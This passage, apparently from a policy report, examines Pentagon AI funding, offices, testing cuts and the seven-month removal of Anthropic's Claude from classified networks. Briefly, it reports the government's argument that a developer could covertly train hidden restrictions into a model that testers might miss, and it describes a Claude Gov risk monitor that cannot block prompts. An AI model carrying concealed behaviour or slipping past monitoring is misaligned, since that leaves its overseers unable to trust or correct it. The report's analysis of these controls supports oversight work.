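The administration asked for nearly all the drone money through reconciliation, outside the yearly spending act. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) reports that Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said this route suited one-time increases and gave the department more freedom over when to commit the money. Drones wear out and software needs updating, so although a large initial purchase of drones or data centres looks like a one-time cost, the department would have to find money for replacements and updates the following year.

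The appropriations committees dislike funding defence through reconciliation. House appropriators called it "risky and uncoordinated", MeriTalk reported. Their Senate counterparts argue that companies invest in new capacity when they expect steady orders, which one-time money does not guarantee. They add that a continuing resolution does not extend programmes funded by reconciliation, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after it passed. The slow spending is the most damaging point, because reconciliation money was supposed to be fast and flexible. The appropriators also have an interest in protecting their own authority, since the armed services committees allocate the defence money in reconciliation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2025 law came without the usual explanatory report tying each provision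 to a line in the budget. This gives the Pentagon more freedom to decide what to buy and makes its purchases harder for members of Congress to trace.

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of the fiscal 2027 request. House Republicans had proposed $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, about $290 billion less than the White House wanted, and the House adopted the budget resolution for it by two votes. The Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the November elections, according to Mesa (2026) in *Trump pushes $350B military bill*. Even the House proposal was mostly for munitions and the cost of current conflicts, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding*. The Democrats then won both chambers. In Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*, the White House budget director concedes that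 reconciliation is no longer the way to reach the full sum and mentions unspecified "different vehicles".

Senate Republican appropriators have offered a partial substitute in their draft bill for the ordinary budget, which adds $3 billion for DAWG, according to their summary, *Defense, 2027*. That is about 13 times what the group received in fiscal 2026 but only about 5 per cent of what the administration requested for it. The bill was still a proposal when Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reported that the House and Senate had not agreed on total spending and that stopgap funding would end on 11 December.

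In March 2026 DAWG's director told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the group had shown how quickly operators, engineers and buyers could move when they worked together. In October, while Congress was debating DAWG's budget, the Pentagon announced that a new task force under Special Operations Command would absorb the group, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. The task force is meant to prepare for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would have purchasing powers like those of a military service. The Pentagon wants Congress to approve those powers, but support looks weak, judging by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

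A smaller budget would hurt drone production and government data centres far more than it would hurt access to commercial models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep funding cheap drones. Agreements the size of the four signed in July 2025 do not require such cuts, because the combined ceiling of those four is less than 0.1 per cent of the $1.1 trillion that the administration requested through the ordinary budget.

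### How much influence $200 million buys

The agreements are small for the developers as well as for the Pentagon. In May 2026 Anthropic reported a revenue run rate of $47 billion, which is what it would take in over a year if sales continued at their recent pace. If the Pentagon spent the whole $200 million in one year, it would contribute about 0.4 per cent of that revenue, or roughly a day and a half of sales. If it spread the spending evenly over two years, the share would fall to 0.2 per cent.

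The Pentagon is too small a customer to decide what a frontier developer's next model will be good at. A developer short of chips and engineers will put them where demand is greatest, which is mostly in civilian business. The Pentagon can still ask for a connection to its data, different safeguards or a military-tuned model, but its money alone gives the developer little reason to agree to something it dislikes. The calculation leaves out other reasons to cooperate, such as patriotism, prestige, the hope of larger contracts and fear of the government's legal powers. The percentage was also higher when Anthropic signed the agreement, because the company was much smaller then.

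The same sum can matter more to one company than to another. Shield AI makes drones and the software that flies them. Its largest federal award on record is a Navy prototype project, to which the government had committed $201.9 million by August 2026, according to Banner and Backbone. Because this is a leading contract for Shield AI, the company has a strong reason to make its software work with a particular ship or radio if the Navy wants that.

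Palantir, the data-analysis company that makes the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built its business on government work, though it also has civilian customers. A traditional arms firm has even less choice of customers, because it cannot sell missiles to the public and needs the government's permission to sell them abroad. The armed forces write the specifications, pay for much of the development and test the results, so they shape these products far more closely than they shape a frontier AI model.

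Even when a supplier depends on defence money, the customer is not necessarily free to switch. Banner and Backbone cites press reports of a civilian example in Britain's health service, where the UK government decided to keep Palantir's £330 million data platform after a review found that ending the contract early would be too disruptive. Ministers plan to seek a British alternative, which might replace it in two years.

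The Pentagon could gain more influence over frontier developers by spending much more. It requested $46 billion for AI infrastructure, almost as much as Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026. But Congress has not approved the request, and much of the money would go to chip makers and data-centre builders.

### What AI companies want from a military customer

If money gives the Pentagon little influence over the largest developers, the contract terms it offers matter more. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, a doctoral thesis in law that Bowne finished in February 2023 and posted publicly in October 2025, investigated which terms attract AI companies. Bowne surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms of different sizes and with different amounts of defence experience, then interviewed some of them to learn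 the reasons for their answers.

Bowne found that the firms regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contract law and purchasing methods, which he considers among the biggest obstacles to working with it. They preferred negotiated contracts that are awarded quickly and allow the work to change as it proceeds. Such contracts suit machine learning, which involves trial and error that is difficult when a contract fixes every requirement at the start.

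Bowne uses these answers to develop his "optimal buyer theory". It draws on social exchange theory, which explains relationships by what each side expects to gain and give up compared with its alternatives. A company with plenty of civilian customers has good alternatives, so the Pentagon has to compete for its attention by being easier to work with. Bowne recommends that the department train its buyers in AI, commercial contracts and other transaction agreements, and that Congress allow wider use of those agreements. He also wants the government to study how its budgeting system affects AI firms, and to develop an ethical framework with industry, universities and international partners.

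The evidence supports some of these recommendations better than others. A survey can show what irritates companies about a customer, but it cannot establish that looser contracts would give the armed forces better or cheaper AI, since companies have an interest in terms that suit them. The firms that answered may also be friendlier to the Pentagon than those that ignored the request. The research took place between 2019 and 2023, before any frontier developer had revenue on the scale of 2026. The central idea probably applies even more strongly to those developers, because their alternatives to defence work have improved.

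The January 2026 strategy follows Bowne's advice on speed and frequent revision but departs from it on negotiation. Hegseth ordered the same clause on permitted uses for every AI service contract, which removed from negotiation one of the terms that a developer with little need of the money is most likely to contest. Bowne's survey asked firms whether they trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically and whether they were comfortable with lethal uses of their technology, which suggests he expected these subjects to be sensitive.

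## Offices, staff and institutional habits

A contract clause or a 30-day deadline has little effect unless an office has the staff to apply it and the authority to overrule colleagues who resist. The Pentagon set up its first central office for AI in 2018. It has since replaced that office, moved the successor down the hierarchy, grouped it with other bodies and renamed it. Of these changes, the renaming had the least effect, except on how much the public can find out.

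### From the JAIC to the SIO

| Date | Change | The office's head reports to |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | The Pentagon creates the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) | Chief information officer |
| February to June 2022 | The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) replaces it | Deputy secretary of defense |
| August 2025 | The CDAO moves down a level | Under secretary for research and engineering |
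| January 2026 | Other innovation bodies join the CDAO under the same official | No change |
| November 2026 | The CDAO becomes the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) | No change |

The JAIC began under the chief information officer, who manages the department's computers and networks. Its job was to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Coordination is weaker than command, because an armed service that runs its own project can ignore the coordinator's advice. The centre's early work included disaster relief, troops' health and predicting when equipment would need repair.

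In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO, which would report directly to her. *Pentagon’s AI, data office fully operational as leadership posts filled* (Demarest, 2022) reported that it absorbed the JAIC, the Advana data platform and a team of software specialists called the Defense Digital Service. Reporting to the deputy secretary, who can settle disputes between services, also gave the office more power. Congress had required the chief data officer to report through the chief information officer, so Hicks kept that formal line in her memo and made the data officer "operationally aligned" with the CDAO.

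Her successor, Steve Feinberg, moved the CDAO under Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief, in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the JAIC, said the move would signal to the force that AI was not a priority. A defence official replied, in MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*, that it would add no layers of review. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy head, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* that the move had made AI more prominent, and that the office could concentrate on delivering AI because it no longer had to run its own business department.

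The history of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, supports Shanahan. The DIU also once reported to the research and engineering chief, and senior officials reportedly thought the arrangement "impeded its influence". Congress then ordered its director to report directly to the defense secretary. But the Department of War's January 2026 strategy gave the demoted CDAO a new power to direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who then corrects the problem or takes it to the deputy secretary. The CDAO can therefore demand more than before, but only with Michael's support, so much of the authority it lost in 2025 has passed to him.

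Hegseth strengthened Michael's position again that month. He put DIU and the Strategic Capabilities Office under Michael's supervision and replaced three overlapping committees with one that Michael leads, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*. By law DIU still reports to the secretary and the Strategic Capabilities Office to the deputy secretary, and only Congress can change that. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* describes both as "operationally aligned" under Michael, the same wording that Hicks had used to work around a statute. Their directors could in principle appeal Michael's decisions, but they would need support from Hegseth or Feinberg.

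An office also needs people who can judge what a supplier offers. In 2025 the CDAO abolished its technology directorate, to which it had allocated more than $340 million for fiscal 2024, according to MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget*. An official said the effect would be minimal because the other directorates had their own technical staff. MeriTalk had also reported that many of the office's leaders and specialists had left since President Trump's second term began. The fewer specialists the office has, the more it must rely on developers' own accounts of their models.

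The change of name began outside the Pentagon on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order, which appears in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing legal definition of AI and leaves earlier regulations and contracts as they are. The official term therefore covers even a program that predicts when a lorry will need new brakes. A reader who takes "Super Intelligence" in the sense researchers use could easily overestimate the software described in a Pentagon document. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted one, rules that now apply to AI might cover different systems, and the new name would begin to affect legal powers.

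The Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. ExecutiveGov reported that the office's programmes, open solicitations and partnerships continued unchanged. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that, according to guidance to Marines, the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use also stayed the same. Michael also sits on Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal work on AI.

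The new website, however, lists only two leaders (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). An earlier version of the CDAO site named at least nine, including the director of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and intelligence. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who now held that post. An anonymous source said that Colonel Molly Solsbury had left it and that several other senior jobs were vacant. The site is still changing and some names may return, but for now a soldier or member of Congress cannot use it to find out who is responsible for a fault in Maven.

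### People who cross over

Cameron Stanley, who has run the CDAO since January 2026, has worked for both the Pentagon and one of its suppliers. He headed Project Maven, which developed AI for military intelligence, from 2021 to 2022, and was then chief data officer for the under secretary for intelligence until 2024, according to CDO Magazine. He then led national security transformation at Amazon Web Services. The Pentagon was already recruiting from industry before Hegseth arrived. Craig Martell, the first head of the CDAO, came from the ride-hailing company Lyft and had never worked at the Pentagon before.

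Caroline Zier, who was deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary, moved in the opposite direction and now leads national security strategic initiatives at OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Despite its headline, the article does not identify her as the person who wrote or set the company's limits.

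Other people hold military and industry positions at the same time. In June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit named Detachment 201. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) lists Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, an adviser at Thinking Machines Lab. McGrew had already left OpenAI, where he had led research, though press accounts often link him to it. Three more people joined in June 2026, one from the internet company Cloudflare, one from the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures and one formerly at Reddit.

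The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* explains that federal rules handle a financial conflict of interest by having the official stay out of the matter, disclose the holding or sell it. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), an Army spokesman said members of the unit must stay out of anything that affects their financial interests and must file a confidential disclosure. Lawyers review each task, and the members may not take part in choosing suppliers. The spokesman did not mention a duty to sell shares. Because the disclosures are confidential, outsiders have to trust the Army's lawyers to apply the rules.

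Such rules work best when officials are choosing between named companies, and are harder to apply to advice given earlier. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said that Sankar could not touch AI programmes as a reservist and had instead helped manage talent. But Miller also credited the first group with helping to adapt methods from self-driving cars to aerial and maritime robots. An Army decision to buy more autonomous machines may benefit an adviser's company years before any competition for a contract begins.

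These careers show that people on each side understand how the other works and can get a hearing there. Proving influence would require more specific evidence, such as a draft requirement that changed after an adviser's meeting, or an award that a competitor should have won under the published criteria. Hegseth signed the AI strategy on 9 January 2026, three days before he announced Stanley's appointment, so only later decisions could show Stanley favouring Amazon in office. Stanley spoke at an AWS event in Washington that year, according to CDAO's *Newsroom*, but that establishes only contact. He might even bargain harder with Amazon than an outsider would, because he knows the company from the inside.

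### Military habits in an AI project

Staff also bring working habits. A ministry laboratory that trained its own models, or a developer that worked mainly for the armed forces, would probably become more secretive. Secrecy protects a model's weights from theft, but it slows research and reduces the number of people who can find a fault. A team on one closed programme might repeat a failure that another team had already fixed. The public cannot assess the further projects in the January strategy's classified annex. Secrecy can also obstruct the government's own inspectors. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, asks whether the Pentagon's testers need more secure workspace to oversee classified programmes.

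Rank and obedience would change who can delay a release. In a company, an engineer who thinks a model is unsafe can argue with a manager or resign. An officer can also object, but must then carry out a lawful order and cannot leave at a few weeks' notice. This makes decisions faster and responsibility clearer, but it may also discourage a junior tester from reporting a result that a general does not want to hear. When DefenseScoop asked why the technology executives in Detachment 201 could not advise the Army as civilians, Miller said that units respond differently to someone in uniform. The Army therefore gave the executives military rank on the basis of their standing in the industry. Miller's answer does not show whether units would also find such an adviser harder to contradict.

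Regular rotation of posts spreads experience and makes it harder for a supplier to build a cosy relationship with one buyer. But someone who expects to leave in two years has reason to prefer projects with quick, visible results, and a successor may not know why earlier staff rejected a design. The two generals who led the JAIC each stayed 18 to 20 months. The first three heads of the CDAO, all civilians, lasted about 13 months on average. Of these five, only Martell stayed longer than the 21 months that the logistics command in the earlier purchasing example waited for its money, and only by a few weeks. Ordinary rotation does not explain all of these departures, since one came at a change of administration and another when Douglas Matty left to work on missile defence.

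Military planners also prepare for the worst case, and the effect on AI depends on what they think that is. They will hurry if they fear that an enemy will deploy a better system first, but slow down and test if they fear that their own system will fail in battle. Hegseth's strategy focuses on the enemy, calling military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and telling officials to judge risks "as if we were at war". A developer that adopted this outlook could justify almost any shortcut by imagining a dangerous enough rival.

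The habit of testing before fielding, by contrast, encourages caution. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to check major weapons independently. In an operational test, ordinary troops use a system in realistic conditions, which can expose problems that engineers missed in the laboratory. For an AI planning assistant, the users would be tired staff officers with incomplete data and a deadline. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) adopted some of this caution at the start. FedScoop's *Pentagon announces new leadership for chief digital, AI office* lists a chief of AI assurance among the office's first leaders in 2022 and mentions a separate division for responsible AI.

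### Start-up habits in the Pentagon

Commercial software companies often release a product early and fix it as users complain. Hegseth wants the Pentagon to do something similar, with small teams that give AI to users and collect their reactions within days. This suits software that changes before a formal test can finish, but users can report only the faults they notice, and a planner may pass on a false figure that looks plausible.

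In 2022 the CDAO's deputy head was already praising the office's "barrier-removal power", as Demarest reported. Hegseth's later strategy broadened what counts as a barrier, listing testing, security approvals, contracting and hiring policies among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate when these hold back rapid fielding. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutes, so testing rules set by Congress are better protected than the Pentagon's own.

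Hegseth had already applied the same distinction to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, in May 2025. His memo said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and expected to save $300 million a year. GAO gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of it.

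| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The total for May 2025 may be too low. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the earlier workforce at 126 posts, 106 of them filled, so the breakdown probably omits some posts. By January 2026 the office had recovered some of its posts. The cyber team was nearly back to its former size, while the land warfare team had about a quarter of its old posts.

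The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell 35 per cent, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Part of the fall came from the Pentagon cancelling some programmes and merging others, rather than from the staff cuts. The thin coverage of fast-track purchases is more worrying for AI, which the Pentagon wants to field quickly. In February 2026 DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for rapid prototyping and fielding, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires. GAO has asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

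The services have their own test organisations, so a programme missing from the list may still go through trials, but no independent official checks whether those trials were good enough. Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops. Hegseth also ordered contractor support to end within seven days, although a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages the digital test data the office relies on.

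Some evidence supports Hegseth. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Robert Behler, who led the office in Trump's first term, had doubted that 30 people could do all its work, especially the annual report to Congress, CBS News reported. DOT&E nevertheless published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March, signed by an official performing the director's duties. This shows that the office can still produce the report, but not how closely the remaining staff examined each weapon. None of the figures isolates AI systems. The administration was also cutting staff across the government at the time, so cost-cutting could explain the reduction without any wish to copy start-ups, but the January strategy treats testing as an obstacle in its own right.

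### Which theory fits

Scholars disagree about what makes militaries change. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen argued that outsiders rarely have the knowledge or standing to transform an armed force in peacetime. In his view, lasting change comes when respected senior officers create a career path for younger ones who practise a new way of fighting. The US Navy learned to use aircraft carriers partly because Admiral William Moffett protected the careers of its aviators. Commissioning executives directly into the middle ranks is nearly the opposite approach. However, Hegseth also ordered every service to appoint an AI integration lead and submit plans for developing talent. Officers usually need more than 20 years to become generals, so it is too early to test Rosen's theory fairly.

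Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compares France, Britain and Germany between the world wars and concludes that armed forces tend to keep to familiar methods until a growing foreign threat leads politicians to intervene. In the late 1930s, for example, British ministers backed fighter defences although the air force's leaders preferred bombers. The theory fits the pressure to adopt AI since 2025, which has come from Hegseth, Feinberg and Michael, all civilians who justify their orders by pointing to rivals abroad. Its expectation of military resistance fits less well. Generals led the JAIC, and ExecutiveGov puts the number of GenAI.mil users at 1.7 million, which does not suggest an organisation that had to be forced to adopt AI.

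*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three reasons why organisations in the same field come to look alike: pressure from those who control money or law, imitation when nobody is sure what works, and the movement of professionals who share the same training. The Pentagon's recent record contains all three. Hegseth's strategy threatens the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. It also treats competition between small teams in the AI industry as a model for the department, and relies on recruits such as Stanley to introduce it.

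The theory also predicts that organisations will copy one another before they know whether the copied practice works. Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* reports that the Navy plans to follow the Army in commissioning executives. The Army has published few details of what its first group achieved, though the Navy may have seen better evidence in private. DiMaggio and Powell still best explain the form the changes have taken, while Posen better explains who imposed them. DiMaggio and Powell's theory is too broad, however, since almost any resemblance between two organisations could come from one of its three causes.

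Neither theory predicts whether the Pentagon will use AI well. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) comes closer, because it explains adoption by how much money and reorganisation an innovation requires. Access to a commercial model is cheap by Pentagon standards, so reorganisation should be the harder part. On this account, a chat assistant that fits into existing jobs will spread quickly, while a system that requires a headquarters to merge branches or abolish posts will spread slowly. GenAI.mil's growth fits the first prediction. Testing the second would require evidence that headquarters had changed who does which job, which the number of user accounts doesn't measure.

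## Classified networks and dependence on suppliers

Removing a model is a more direct test of how far the Pentagon depends on it than counting user accounts, which is a poor measure. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from all its systems, which took about seven months. Much of what outsiders know about how a commercial model runs on a classified network became public through the lawsuits over that order.

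### How a commercial model gets in

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest public account. Its technical details come mainly from Anthropic's declarations, but the government offered no evidence against them.

Approval of a model begins with the company that develops it. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance, which allows a firm to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the government's central purchasing agency also authorised Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5, the cloud tiers for sensitive but unclassified data. Until the model is delivered, the developer makes all decisions about it, and the ministry can only refuse to accept it.

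Anthropic then hands the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. The cloud company and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with established baselines and human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

The government's strongest argument in the case was that Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivery to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgements. Testers can try only a limited number of prompts, so they could miss behaviour that appears in rare circumstances. This is true of every developer's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box". According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a federal appeals court nevertheless held in September 2026 that Anthropic had "manipulated"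 Claude, as a procurement security law uses the term, by training restrictions into it.

Once approved, the model runs in a closed cloud, which for Claude belonged to AWS. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon did not rely on Anthropic's assurance that it could no longer change or disable the model, and worked with cloud providers to make sure Anthropic could not do so.

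A contractor connects the model to military data. Anthropic does not see the prompts or the documents, so it cannot learn from Claude's mistakes on secret material unless someone on the government's side reports them. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores, so any record of misuse stays with the organisations whose staff might be responsible for it.

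Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the government and AWS must both approve after another round of tests. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned in a March memo that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced", but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that a deployed model does not change by itself. The Pentagon therefore needs Anthropic to supply the next model but not to keep the current one running.

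A ministry that has a working copy of an AI system may lack the right to alter it. The Business Law Today legal analysis *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the Pentagon needs AI systems it can modify and upgrade, but that its strategy for acquiring the intellectual property rights has become conflicted.

### GenAI.mil, Maven and the War Data Platform

Most Pentagon staff encounter commercial AI through GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026). The platform added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). A Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that an Army corps had used the platform to produce a set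 of operations orders in about six weeks instead of nine to 12 months. The official did not say how much of the time saved was due to the AI.

Average use of GenAI.mil is light. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reports that 1.3 million people wrote "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months, or between one and three per person per week, though a smaller group may use it heavily. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an unnamed official said that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not reach an email inbox or link to other programs.

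The same official complained of being unable to build agents, but the department counts hundreds of thousands of them on the platform. They may be using the word differently, since "agent" can mean either a saved set of instructions for a chatbot or a program that carries out a task across several systems. A large number of saved instruction sets would not show that GenAI.mil had become hard to replace.

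The Maven Smart System is much more deeply connected. Palantir operates it, and analysts use it to find and organise satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. They feed this material to Claude or another language model for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to a BBC report republished in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Officials also use the system to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. The language model is one component of Maven, and Palantir supplies the software that links it to the data and the users.

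In 2026 the Pentagon removed the best-known model from Maven, but it also moved to make the platform a programme of record. This status protects Maven from losing its funding between prototype and full adoption. It also makes Palantir harder to replace, because staff build more of their work inside its product with each year of secure funding.

The War Data Platform, developed from the older Advana platform, is the department's attempt to give its AI systems a common source of data. The department can quickly replace one model with another only if both can reach the same data in the same form. If the connections between models and data exist only inside Maven, the Pentagon needs Palantir's help every time it changes models. A data platform under the department's own control would reduce this dependence on Palantir, provided that Maven and other systems draw on it.

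### Eight companies on the classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. The first version of the announcement, reported in Tom's Hardware's *The Pentagon announces AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia*, named SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS. The department then added Oracle. All eight companies are to provide resources for "lawful operational use" at both levels. The announcement includes no prices or explanation of who may update or withdraw a model, so the arrangements for Claude may not apply to the newcomers.

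The eight companies have different roles. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, offer leading closed models. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle matter here mainly as hosts, though Google can also host models. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI systems run on and publishes open-weight models. Reflection is a start-up that also works on open-weight models. The Pentagon therefore gained about three direct substitutes for Claude and more places to run them.

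### Removing Claude

Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that the Pentagon would stop using Anthropic's products within six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military used Claude in the campaign. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer set a 180-day limit, which ended on 1 September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

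Much of the work of replacing Claude lay outside the model. According to *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Military Times, Maven used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Staff expected to lose the agents they had made to search large collections of data, and some went back to searching by hand in Excel. The replacements also needed security certification, which Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated could take 12 to 18 months.

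The Pentagon says it finished sooner than that. Saunders may still be right, because the department may have given the work unusual priority and some of the new suppliers may already have held the necessary approvals. Not all of the seven months went to technical work. Some staff deliberately delayed because they were still using Claude to create workflows, and others prepared to return to it because they expected Anthropic and the government to settle.

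Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of President Trump's order, and the Treasury had no Anthropic models available by the end of the following week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Those agencies probably used Claude mostly as a separate assistant, which an administrator can remove by closing accounts. If so, how hard it is to switch depends more on how deeply a model is connected to other systems than on how good the model is.

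On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not say whether the figure counted systems, users or requests. He also said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a spokesperson confirmed this to the publication.

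Several people familiar with the matter gave the BBC a different account, saying that staff had still been using Claude a week earlier, including for operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. Both accounts would be partly true if Palantir had moved the main workflows but left Claude available to some users, which is possible. Some of the BBC's sources were former officials and may have had outdated information. Only the department has said that it finished, and by its own account it did so 34 days late.

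Opinions of the replacements also differed. Michael said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok "way faster" than both. In March an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to praise its competitors, while the contractor was complaining about extra work. ChatGPT may also have improved in the six months between the two remarks. A fair comparison would require giving each model the same military tasks and having the answers scored by graders who don't know which model wrote them.

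The Pentagon had fairly good conditions for switching models. Anthropic had offered to help with a transition, several rivals wanted the work, and the old model kept running while its replacements were prepared. A ministry that rented access to a model on the developer's servers would have had no guarantee that the old model would keep running. If a security flaw had forced the Pentagon to remove Claude overnight, far more staff would have gone back to using Excel.

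### A design for replaceable models

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a way to make such a change less disruptive. It defines "decision sovereignty" as the state keeping authority over six parts of an AI-supported decision, even when companies supply the models. The table applies this definition to Claude's position on the classified networks before the dispute.

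| Part of the decision | What the state must control | Claude before the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | The Pentagon, within Anthropic's contractual limits |
| Routing | Which model receives a task, and what happens if it fails | The Pentagon, but with no second frontier model to choose |
| Version | When to keep, replace or restore a model | The Pentagon and AWS, though only Anthropic could make a new version |
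| Constraint | Refusals, limits on use and when to consult a superior | Shared, because Anthropic trained the model and wrote the usage policy |
| Audit | Logs and records of where information came from | The government's side |
| Action | Final approval | The Pentagon |

By this measure the Pentagon already held most of the powers that Wei and Shu recommend. Its clearest weaknesses were in routing and constraint.

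In one proposed design, the system first labels incoming data with its source and reliability. One or more commercial models then produce summaries or options, but never commands. State-controlled software converts these outputs into a common format, chooses between models and switches to another if one fails. It also applies the state's limits before a human reviewer sees the result. An authorised person decides whether to act, and a log records the model's version, the prompts, the rules that applied and any human changes. Because the rules and records are stored outside the models, the ministry keeps them when it replaces a model.

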